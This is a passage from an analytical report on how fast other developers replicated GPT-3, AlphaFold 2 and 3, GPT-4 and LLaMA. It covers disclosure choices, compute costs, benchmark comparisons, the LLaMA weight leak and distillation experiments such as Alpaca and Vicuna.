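NVIDIA's Megatron-LM is the clearest example. It began in 2019 as the code for NVIDIA's enlarged version of GPT-2. In April 2021 NVIDIA researchers and their colleagues published a paper on training a model across thousands of chips by combining several ways of splitting it up. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used the Megatron-LM code, and all but Meta seem to have combined it with DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft. Black found both tools frustrating but was glad to have them, and called Megatron-LM "really fast".

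Data spread the same way. EleutherAI published the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier thinks this may have saved Meta more than a week, though he is unsure, because unfamiliar data can cause as much trouble as it saves. He judged tools to be the most important part of the cascade, followed by the details that accumulated across many papers, and then by datasets and smaller models. A follower can see from a smaller model exactly how its developer implemented the design, but still has to train a larger one from scratch.

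OpenAI could delay some followers by keeping its own code private, but it had no control over what NVIDIA, Microsoft or EleutherAI published.

### Publicity and the six-month estimate

Cottier put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up replication. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by writing a deliberately dry paper that discussed the model's weaknesses and publishing it without the usual blog post. For about six weeks after publication, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020, when people with access to the API began posting examples on Twitter, and peaked in the week of 19 July. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software.

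Hosted access therefore showed a wide audience what the model could do, which the method paper had not. It is less clear whether this influenced the leading developers. Researchers at DeepMind and Google could find an OpenAI paper without Twitter, and Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the excitement changed their plans. Publicity seems more likely to have influenced the later wave of companies and volunteers.

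His estimate that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months started from a related question: when would experts have expected a model trained with this much compute? He combined three answers:

- Average trends in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's publication (weight 30%).
- The upper end of the trend, where the most ambitious projects lie, pointed to July 2020, 2 months after (weight 50%).
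- One researcher thought that GPT-3 had pushed other companies forward by about a year (weight 20%).

The weighted average is 11 months. Cottier then cut it to six because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise, and interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. He also widened the range to 1–18 months because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

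Taken at face value, the estimate means that DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher around June 2021 instead of December 2020, 13 months after GPT-3's publication instead of 7. GPT-3 plausibly did speed DeepMind up. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". How much time it saved is much less certain, because a model can be ahead of the trend in compute without its rivals having waited for it before scaling up their own. Cottier also couldn't separate the paper's effect from the effects of publicity or of inside knowledge that reached rivals earlier.

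Google's experience suggests that the lag depends on more than disclosure. Google could read the GPT-3 paper on the same day as DeepMind and had the means to act on it. But Cottier estimates that Google took 18 months to train PaLM, a better model than GPT-3, while DeepMind took 7 months to train one. He attributes the difference to DeepMind's existing interest in much larger language models and Google's other priorities.

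## AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3: results shown before the code

Most groups that wanted to match GPT-3 could read its method but couldn't pay for the training run. In protein structure prediction, by contrast, a university group can afford to train a competitive model, so what the leader reveals about its method matters more. DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) disclosed its structure prediction systems AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in different ways.

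A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, biologists knew billions of sequences but had determined only about 100,000 different shapes. The field's main contest, CASP, has tested prediction methods on unpublished shapes every two years since 1994. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who wrote *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), helped to judge it. One measure of error is roughly the average distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre).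 Another common score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the chain lies close to its true position. For two molecules bound together, researchers also score the contact between them, and a DockQ score above 0.23 counts as a success.

### RoseTTAFold, built from a conference talk

AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14 between May and July 2020. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. DeepMind presented the results and a short outline of the design at a conference late that year, but did not publish the paper, code and weights until July 2021.

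David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come second in the contest. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what the group learned from DeepMind's presentation:

- AlphaFold 2 read the aligned sequences of related proteins directly, whereas earlier programs used statistics derived from them. (Amino acids that change together over the course of evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.)
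- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the chain to each other better than the older technique of convolution.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
- A further component adjusted the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all the parts together, from the final coordinates back to the input sequence.

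The outline did not explain how the tracks exchanged information, so Baker's group tried many arrangements. Its first two-track network did considerably better than the program it had entered in CASP14. The group then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, so that the network could revise the sequence information, the distances and the coordinates together. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, computed the coordinates only after it had finished processing the other two. The three-track network, RoseTTAFold, clearly beat every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2, which remained more accurate.

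Baek and colleagues thought hardware might explain part of the remaining gap. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. They also used much less compute for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein. For a protein of under 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half of database searches and then about ten minutes on one gaming GPU. The main paper gives these figures for prediction but none for training.

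RoseTTAFold's paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as AlphaFold 2's and about seven months after the conference. The system had been competing since 15 May in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, where it outperformed all the other public servers. Measured to that May date, the lag was about five and a half months from the talk, or about a year from AlphaFold 2's own blind test.

It is hard to say how much of this speed came from the outline and how much from knowing that such accuracy was possible. The outline probably helped a lot, since the group's first network built on these ideas soon overtook a method the group had refined for years. But Baker's group, as the runner-up, needed less help than any other follower, so its success doesn't show that an average laboratory could have done the same with five design ideas.

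### What was still missing from AlphaFold 2's release

DeepMind's code and weights let anyone run AlphaFold 2, and other researchers found almost immediately that simple changes to the input produced surprisingly accurate predictions of how proteins bind to one another. But DeepMind did not release the training code or the alignments of related sequences that it had computed for training. Without these, outsiders could adjust the existing model but could not easily train a new version from scratch. DeepMind had both, and retrained the system on groups of interacting proteins to produce AlphaFold-Multimer.

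Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University co-founded the OpenFold project in 2021 to supply the missing parts. The raw data were public, but producing the alignments took four million hours of donated compute, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The project released its code and the first 400,000 alignments on 22 June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind's release, and kept improving the model. Other groups were attempting the same thing; *HelixFold* (2022), for example, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in Baidu's programming framework.

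*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full training run took about 50,000 GPU hours, and that the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. The team used 44 NVIDIA A100 chips, which implies about seven weeks of training. Even if the chips had always run at their theoretical top speed, the total would be under 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. On 90 protein sections from the next CASP contest, OpenFold scored 73.8 on GDT_TS and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

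OpenFold replicated AlphaFold 2 closely but not independently. *OpenProteinSet*, the paper on the project's training data, explains that the team used AlphaFold 2's weights to predict structures for about 270,000 proteins, then trained OpenFold partly on those predictions. Training its own model for this step would have cost too much. The open weights therefore saved the team work as well as giving it a model to match.

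The eleven-month lag may also partly reflect a weaker incentive to finish quickly. By the time OpenFold appeared, anyone who just wanted accurate predictions could get them from AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold's developers had less information to work from and finished sooner, but they were trying to give biologists something that nobody outside DeepMind had.

### AlphaFold 3 and the protest over its code

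Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its final stage is a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) included pseudocode, which describes each algorithm step by step but cannot be run on a computer. It also included diagrams of the network and tables of training settings, but no working code or weights. Outsiders could use the model for non-commercial work through a website, which limited them to ten predictions a day and a short list of small molecules. OpenAI had disclosed GPT-3 in much the same way,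 with a method paper and hosted access.

Structural biologists were used to fuller disclosure. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to Nature by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues that more than 1,000 scientists signed, complained that the website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody could check one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months.

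Nature's rules require authors to make data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as quoted in the GGR Newsletter, a student publication. The journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the exception in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said Nature accepts that some code cannot be open, for reasons that can include biosecurity, and in those cases asks authors for alternatives such as pseudocode. The Fraser Lab, whose head also co-wrote the letter, rejected the common argument that companies would publish nothing without such exceptions, calling it a canard.

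DeepMind's main reason was commercial, since Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. After the protest, DeepMind doubled the daily limit and promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024, and two weeks later Nature attached a notice, *Addendum*, to the original paper. Academics could apply for the weights, and *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) gives the wait as two to three days. The terms prohibited commercial use, further training and distillation, and left access to DeepMind's discretion.

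### Reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode

By the time DeepMind released the code, other developers had already built their own versions.

| Model and developer | Public | Terms at first release |
|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3: Baidu | August 2024 | Academic use |
| Chai-1: Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Limits on commercial use; no training code |
| Protenix: ByteDance | Late 2024 | Non-commercial at first, later permissive |
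| Boltz-1: Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | Weights, data and all code free for any use |
| OpenFold3-preview: OpenFold | October 2025 | Open, including for commercial use |

The letter's estimate of months was about right. Chai-1 came out four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and Boltz-1 came out six months after it. DeepMind had released its code only about a week before Boltz-1, too late for the code to have helped with Boltz-1's training. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, say that they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its paper's supplement.

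In a comparison on 541 recent structures and 66 from a CASP contest, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 performed about equally well. AlphaFold 3 had slightly better overall accuracy, probably because DeepMind had used extra training data for RNA and DNA. Its small lead in predicting contacts between proteins was within the margin of error. The models differed more on whether their predictions were physically possible, with no overlapping atoms or impossible bonds. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed all of these checks, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. A later version, Boltz-1x, corrects such errors while it makes a prediction, and 97% of its predictions passed.

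The Boltz team was testing its own model, and later comparisons rate the followers lower. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a June 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how antibodies bind to their targets in 47.9% of cases on the FoldBench benchmark, well ahead of other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from July 2026, places even Boltz-2, released in June 2025, slightly below AlphaFold 3 in structural accuracy. For most uses, followers seem to have caught up in six months, but for antibodies they still hadn't after two years, and that gap matters because antibodies are important in drug development.

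Training Boltz-1 also took roughly a quarter of the compute used for AlphaFold 3, according to Wohlwend and colleagues, who credit part of the saving to their own improvements. Its training run had 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 8.7 million examples. AlphaFold 3's had nearly 150,000 steps of 256, or about 38 million.

Groups reproducing AlphaFold 3 also had help from earlier releases. Boltz-1 was trained on 270,000 structures that OpenFold had predicted with AlphaFold 2's weights, and it borrowed a memory-saving technique from OpenFold's code. Cottier described a similar cascade for GPT-3, but this one began with the leader's own earlier release. DeepMind's openness about AlphaFold 2 in 2021 made it easier for outsiders to reproduce AlphaFold 3, which it restricted in 2024.

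The pseudocode still left the Boltz team with choices to test. In one part of the network, the published steps lacked the usual shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output to make training easier. The team added it and found that the model improved. It had the resources to test such changes only on smaller models, and had to assume that the results would hold at full size.

OpenFold took seventeen months to release even a preview of its AlphaFold 3 replication, largely because it also set out to rebuild DeepMind's training data. DeepMind had supplemented the experimental structures with tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, about a hundred times as much data as OpenFold had needed to generate when it replicated AlphaFold 2. Understanding AI reports that the project used about $17 million of donated compute, mostly to generate data, and that pharmaceutical companies support it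 partly to avoid depending on Google. AlQuraishi also found the model harder to train, because improving its predictions for one type of molecule could make them worse for another. Boltz-1's developers skipped most of this work and still got close to AlphaFold 3's results. A comparable system can therefore cost far less than a faithful replication, although the missing data may be why Boltz-1 was weaker on RNA and DNA.

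### Why these lags may not apply to language models

A university group released comparable weights about six months after AlphaFold 3's paper. Outsiders waited about 26 months for weights comparable to GPT-3's after its paper, if GLM-130B counts. The two disclosures were so similar in form that form can't explain the difference. The cost of training probably explains much of it.

Other conditions favoured followers in biology. DeepMind trained AlphaFold mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and on public databases of sequences. A language-model developer can collect text from the web, but has to reconstruct how a rival filtered and supplemented it. CASP and newly published structures gave everyone the same benchmark, so a follower could tell how far behind it was. Many academics in the field already understood the problem and wanted a model they could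 modify.

Because compute and data were less of an obstacle, these cases show more clearly what a skilled group can do with a partial description, but they are less useful for measuring how much a fuller description helps. Later groups came closer to matching AlphaFold 3 from pseudocode than Baker's group had come to matching AlphaFold 2 from an outline, and they took about as long. The extra detail plausibly helped, but by 2024 these groups also had AlphaFold 2's weights, OpenFold's data and more money.

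For language models, the closest equivalent to Baker's group or the Boltz team is a well-equipped rival company, not a university group. Applying the six-month figure to language models would therefore greatly overstate how quickly a frontier model becomes widely available.

Protein prediction may be losing some of these advantages. *Boltz-2* added predictions of how tightly a drug binds to a protein, and *SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) described ByteDance's effort to scale up this kind of model. On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page report that gave test results but almost nothing about the method. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*, the company said IsoDDE was twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on drug–protein structures unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic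 offered no public access and said it had no plans to reveal how the system worked. Defenders of Nature's exception could cite this as an example of a company withholding its methods, although Isomorphic was selling drug-discovery work and might have kept its methods secret under any journal's rules.

AlQuraishi compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4 in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but said that outsiders knew "nothing of the details". By September, Aureka Research had released code named OpenDDE, which *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) cites. The name suggests an open counterpart to IsoDDE, but doesn't show that it performs as well. Researchers disagree about what a follower would need. A scientist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures,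 which could account for some of the improvement. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. If he is right, followers mainly lack the method and could work it out as they did before, but if private data were essential, even a complete description of the method would not be enough.

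## GPT-4 and LLaMA in 2023: a report without methods, and weights that leaked

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model in public use. As Isomorphic would do with IsoDDE three years later, OpenAI published test results but disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. Eighteen days before GPT-4's release, Meta had published a method paper on LLaMA, a family of weaker models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. Outsiders could therefore download, run and modify LLaMA, but could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's servers.

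### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes two sentences to how the company made the model. OpenAI trained a Transformer, the standard design for language models, to predict the next token in public and licensed data. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to improve later ones. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset construction and the details of the training method.

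OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for leaving methods out of the GPT-4 report, but didn't say how much weight each carried. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to balance these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

"GPT-4 Technical Report" gave detailed results. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. GPT-4 also passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

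OpenAI also revealed that scaling up had worked as planned. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, the company's staff accurately predicted the model's final loss from small models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*, where *L* is the loss and *C* the compute. They published the form of the curve but not the fitted constants, and drew the graph with GPT-4's compute set to 1, which hid the real figure. But a rival deciding whether to pay for a much larger model now had evidence that size still brought predictable gains. Cottier thought such evidence had mattered most to the companies that followed GPT-3.

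OpenAI expected the release of GPT-4 to speed up its competitors. The risk of a race was one reason it gave for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before launch. It also recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 less than GPT-3 would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet can have limited effect when people can try a new capability themselves. It gave no figures for any of these effects, so it is unclear how much a quieter launch would have slowed competitors.

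### When other developers matched GPT-4

Google was the first to announce that it had matched GPT-4. It presented Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023, nearly nine months after GPT-4, and opened it to subscribers in February 2024. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, but it had the model generate up to 32 worked answers to each question. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under the simpler procedure that OpenAI had used to get 86.4% for GPT-4, so whether Google had caught up by December depends on which procedure is used.

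Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, is a clearer case. It scores slightly above the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The table gives these scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model and developer | Public | Months after GPT-4 | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | – | 125.6 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Withheld |
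| Claude 3 Opus: Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 12 | 126.8 | No estimate | Withheld |
| DeepSeek-V2: DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 14 | 125.3 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Public |
| Qwen2-72B: Alibaba | 7 June 2024 | 15 | 125.5 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Public |
| Llama 3.1 405B: Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 128.1 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Public |

By this count, open-weight models took about 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4. The first to pass it did so after about 16 months, but two Chinese models had come within 0.3 points one or two months earlier. A difference that small means very little, since OpenAI's own June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.1, 3.5 points below the March version.

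Other measures broadly agree on the order. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that Claude 3 Opus clearly improved on GPT-4 in March 2024, while an open-weight model, Meta's 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's own tests, in which the 405B model beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on all five general and coding benchmarks but trailed OpenAI's newer GPT-4o on four of them.

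Judging by a single benchmark can give a very different date for when others matched GPT-4. The smallest of Meta's own models in that comparison, with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on HumanEval, above the 67.0% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But it scored 69.4% on MMLU, about the level of GPT-3.5, so it was not a match for GPT-4 overall.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for open-weight models. When scores on four benchmarks from the period were averaged, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model in the comparison to overtake even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. But the comparison covered only a few models that experts regarded as the best of their time, and may have left out an earlier one that would have overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch's scores put Meta's Llama 3 70B ahead of a late-2023 version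 of GPT-3.5 Turbo by April 2024.

These lags all start from GPT-4's release, but Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI had finished training it 218 days earlier, in early August 2022. Counting from then adds about seven months to each lag, making it 19 months to Claude 3 Opus and nearly two years to Llama 3.1 405B. These longer lags overstate how far behind the followers were, because they run from the end of OpenAI's training to the followers' release dates. They are a better guide to how long OpenAI had a GPT-4-level model before the public could use an equivalent from another developer.

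Followers matched GPT-4 sooner than they had matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 and used nearly 70 times as much compute to train it. Outsiders waited about 26 months for weights comparable to GPT-3's, if GLM-130B counts, and 14 to 16 months for weights comparable to GPT-4's. Withholding the method may still have slowed followers, but other changes seem to have outweighed the delay. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave followers a much stronger commercial reason to invest in large language models, and they also had better chips and two more years of public research.

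### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta disclosed much more about a less capable system. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It lists the share of training data from each of seven sources, the changes to the standard transformer design, the learning rates and the batch sizes. Meta used only public data, and trained small models on far more text than usual so that they would be cheap to run. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, though it was less than a tenth of the size.

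The largest model, LLaMA-65B, was competitive with the best models that DeepMind and Google had described in 2022 but well behind GPT-4. It scored 63.4% on MMLU, and Epoch gives it an ECI of 110.9. Training it took about a fortieth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

Training LLaMA still took a lot of compute. The final run for the 65-billion-parameter model took about a million GPU-hours, or roughly 21 days on 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips. Meta estimated that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours, including 777 for the four final runs. The project therefore used about 3.4 times the energy of its final runs, which fits Cottier's assumption that total compute is two to five times that of the final run.

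Meta released the LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research, and reviewed applications for the weights case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop, and copies spread quickly. By the next day, a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* was running the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Meta told CyberScoop that it shared such models with researchers to help evaluate them.

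Within another ten days, hobbyists had the smallest model running on ordinary devices. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that the model could run on a Pixel 5, an older phone, at one second per token.

### Chatbots for a few hundred dollars

LLaMA's main weakness as a product was that it only continued text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Turning it into a chatbot required fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little more on a much smaller set of examples. Two university teams got those examples from OpenAI's models.

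Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford published the first result, *Alpaca*, on 13 March. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers, and prompted text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to produce 52,000 more. This cost less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100.

Five of the student authors compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and that of OpenAI's model in 89. The team cautioned that the test was small and that Alpaca often produced false statements. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

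LMSYS, a group of researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, built on Alpaca's training scripts. According to *Vicuna* (2023), on 30 March it fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. LMSYS used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions, and the fine-tuned model, Vicuna, got a total score that was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation" and warned that GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics and code.

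These costs cover only the last step. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to train the model that Stanford fine-tuned in 24 GPU-hours. At the hourly price Stanford paid, the original run would have cost up to about $340,000, excluding failed runs and experiments. Vicuna's training took roughly a seven-hundredth of the GPU time used to train its starting model.

It is hard to say how much of this depended on the leak. Alpaca would probably have appeared without it, since university researchers could apply for the weights and the Stanford team asked Meta for guidance before releasing its own modified version. The leak mattered more for hobbyists, whom Meta would have had little reason to approve, and for how quickly many people could test each other's ideas.

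Taori and colleagues acknowledged that publishing their recipe "reveals the feasibility of certain capabilities" to people who might misuse them, as well as to those who might build defences. They thought that also releasing the data and code added little risk, because the recipe was so simple. They barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. Such a ban is hard to enforce once the data are public.

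### Rebuilding LLaMA from its paper

The leaked LLaMA weights came without permission for commercial use, so anyone who wanted to use the model commercially still had a reason to replicate it. The cloud company Together AI and several universities began by reconstructing the training data. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* that Meta had described each of the seven data sources in about a paragraph, which left many choices open.

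The web pages were the largest source. Meta had filtered out low-quality pages with a classifier, a small program that scored each page by how much it resembled the pages Wikipedia cites. Meta had not said exactly which snapshots of the web it used or described the classifier in detail. The RedPajama team chose five snapshots, trained its own classifier on pages that Wikipedia links to, and set the cutoff to keep about as much text as Meta had. The team also had to write its own rules for discarding poor computer code. The full dataset had about 1.2 trillion tokens.

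The team then trained models on Summit, a US government supercomputer. Epoch dates the first 7-billion-parameter version to 4 May 2023, ten weeks after Meta's release. On a broad set of Stanford benchmarks, the RedPajama model scored 4.1 points lower than the LLaMA model of the same size. It did about as well on tasks that required a written answer, but worse on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers.

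Weber and colleagues suspect two causes. Summit's older chips forced them to use a less stable number format and a lower learning rate, and their data probably differed from Meta's in ways they couldn't identify. They didn't separate the two effects, so we can't tell how much of the 4.1-point difference came from the missing details about data.

A second project, OpenLLaMA, used the RedPajama data to train another model of the same size and released it under a permissive licence. Epoch dates it to 7 June, just over three months after LLaMA. Both projects had a much fuller description of LLaMA than OpenAI had published of GPT-4, and a finished model to compare theirs with. They also worked on LLaMA's smaller sizes, which took less compute to train. The 65-billion-parameter version had taken twelve times as many GPU-hours as the 7-billion one.

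In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which people could download and use in most commercial products, so there was less commercial reason to rebuild LLaMA. The rebuilt data remained useful, and the Allen Institute for AI, Salesforce and the data company Snowflake all used RedPajama datasets in training their own later models.

### The test of imitation

The cheap chatbots led some people to think the leading companies had lost their advantage. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". The researcher argued that volunteers working with LLaMA were improving small models so quickly and cheaply that Google and OpenAI had no lasting protection against the competition.

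Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether followers could catch up by copying a proprietary model's outputs. They collected nearly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had shared, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of them. About 70 paid raters then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which.

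The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4 gave similar ratings when the researchers used it as a judge. But on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, imitation did not improve the models and sometimes made them worse.

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 20% |
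| After general ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% | 31% |

The imitation models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The imitation models also wrote as confidently as ChatGPT, so raters who didn't know a subject could easily miss an error. The researchers had removed programming questions from the human comparison because the raters couldn't check the answers reliably, so the comparison left out one of the areas where mistakes are easiest to prove.

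Starting with a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gains most of its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. Their largest dataset had less than a five-thousandth as many tokens as Meta used to train the underlying LLaMA models. They thought broad imitation might work with a much larger and more varied dataset, but did not know whether it would be worth the effort.

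The third row of the table shows that narrow imitation already worked. With only 6,000 relevant examples, the 13-billion-parameter model closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Meta had found a similar gain without copying ChatGPT, when brief fine-tuning on written instructions raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. The imitation experiment is therefore good evidence that training on general chat conversations doesn't transfer a model's abilities, but weaker evidence about distillation as a whole. It also used only simple ways of collecting data and one training method, as the paper acknowledges.

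In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from R1, its model for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch gives the result an ECI of 136.4, against 127.5 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 138.0 for R1 itself. Distillation had closed most of the gap in measured ability. DeepSeek had a far stronger starting model than the Berkeley team, and R1's outputs included its reasoning as well as its answers. The result fits the Berkeley finding that the starting model matters, but it contradicts any general claim that followers can copy only a model's style.

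### What LLaMA's weights did not supply

Meta's own progress is the best evidence of how far LLaMA's weights were from frontier capability. Meta had the weights first, along with the training code, data and chips. It still needed 17 months, and a model trained with about 70 times the compute of LLaMA-65B, to pass GPT-4. A hobbyist with the leaked files could adapt LLaMA in an afternoon but had none of the resources to train a model that could pass GPT-4.

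DeepSeek-V2 came within a fraction of a point of GPT-4 on Epoch's index with only about twice the estimated compute of LLaMA-65B, so DeepSeek must have made much better use of its chips, its data or both. Developers could study LLaMA's weights to see what Meta had built in early 2023, but they had to learn later improvements from other people's papers or their own experiments.

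## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: a hidden method, then a published one

One of the largest of those later improvements was o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI published o1's results but hid its method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published its weights and a paper on how it was made. Some developers therefore tried to replicate the capability without a published method, while others had one for nearly the same capability. Comparing the two groups is imperfect because the second had also seen o1.

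### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before it answers. Before o1, a May 2022 paper had popularised adding "think step by step" to a prompt, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* described o1 as a specialised extension of that technique. But models learn mostly from finished explanations, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to the answer.

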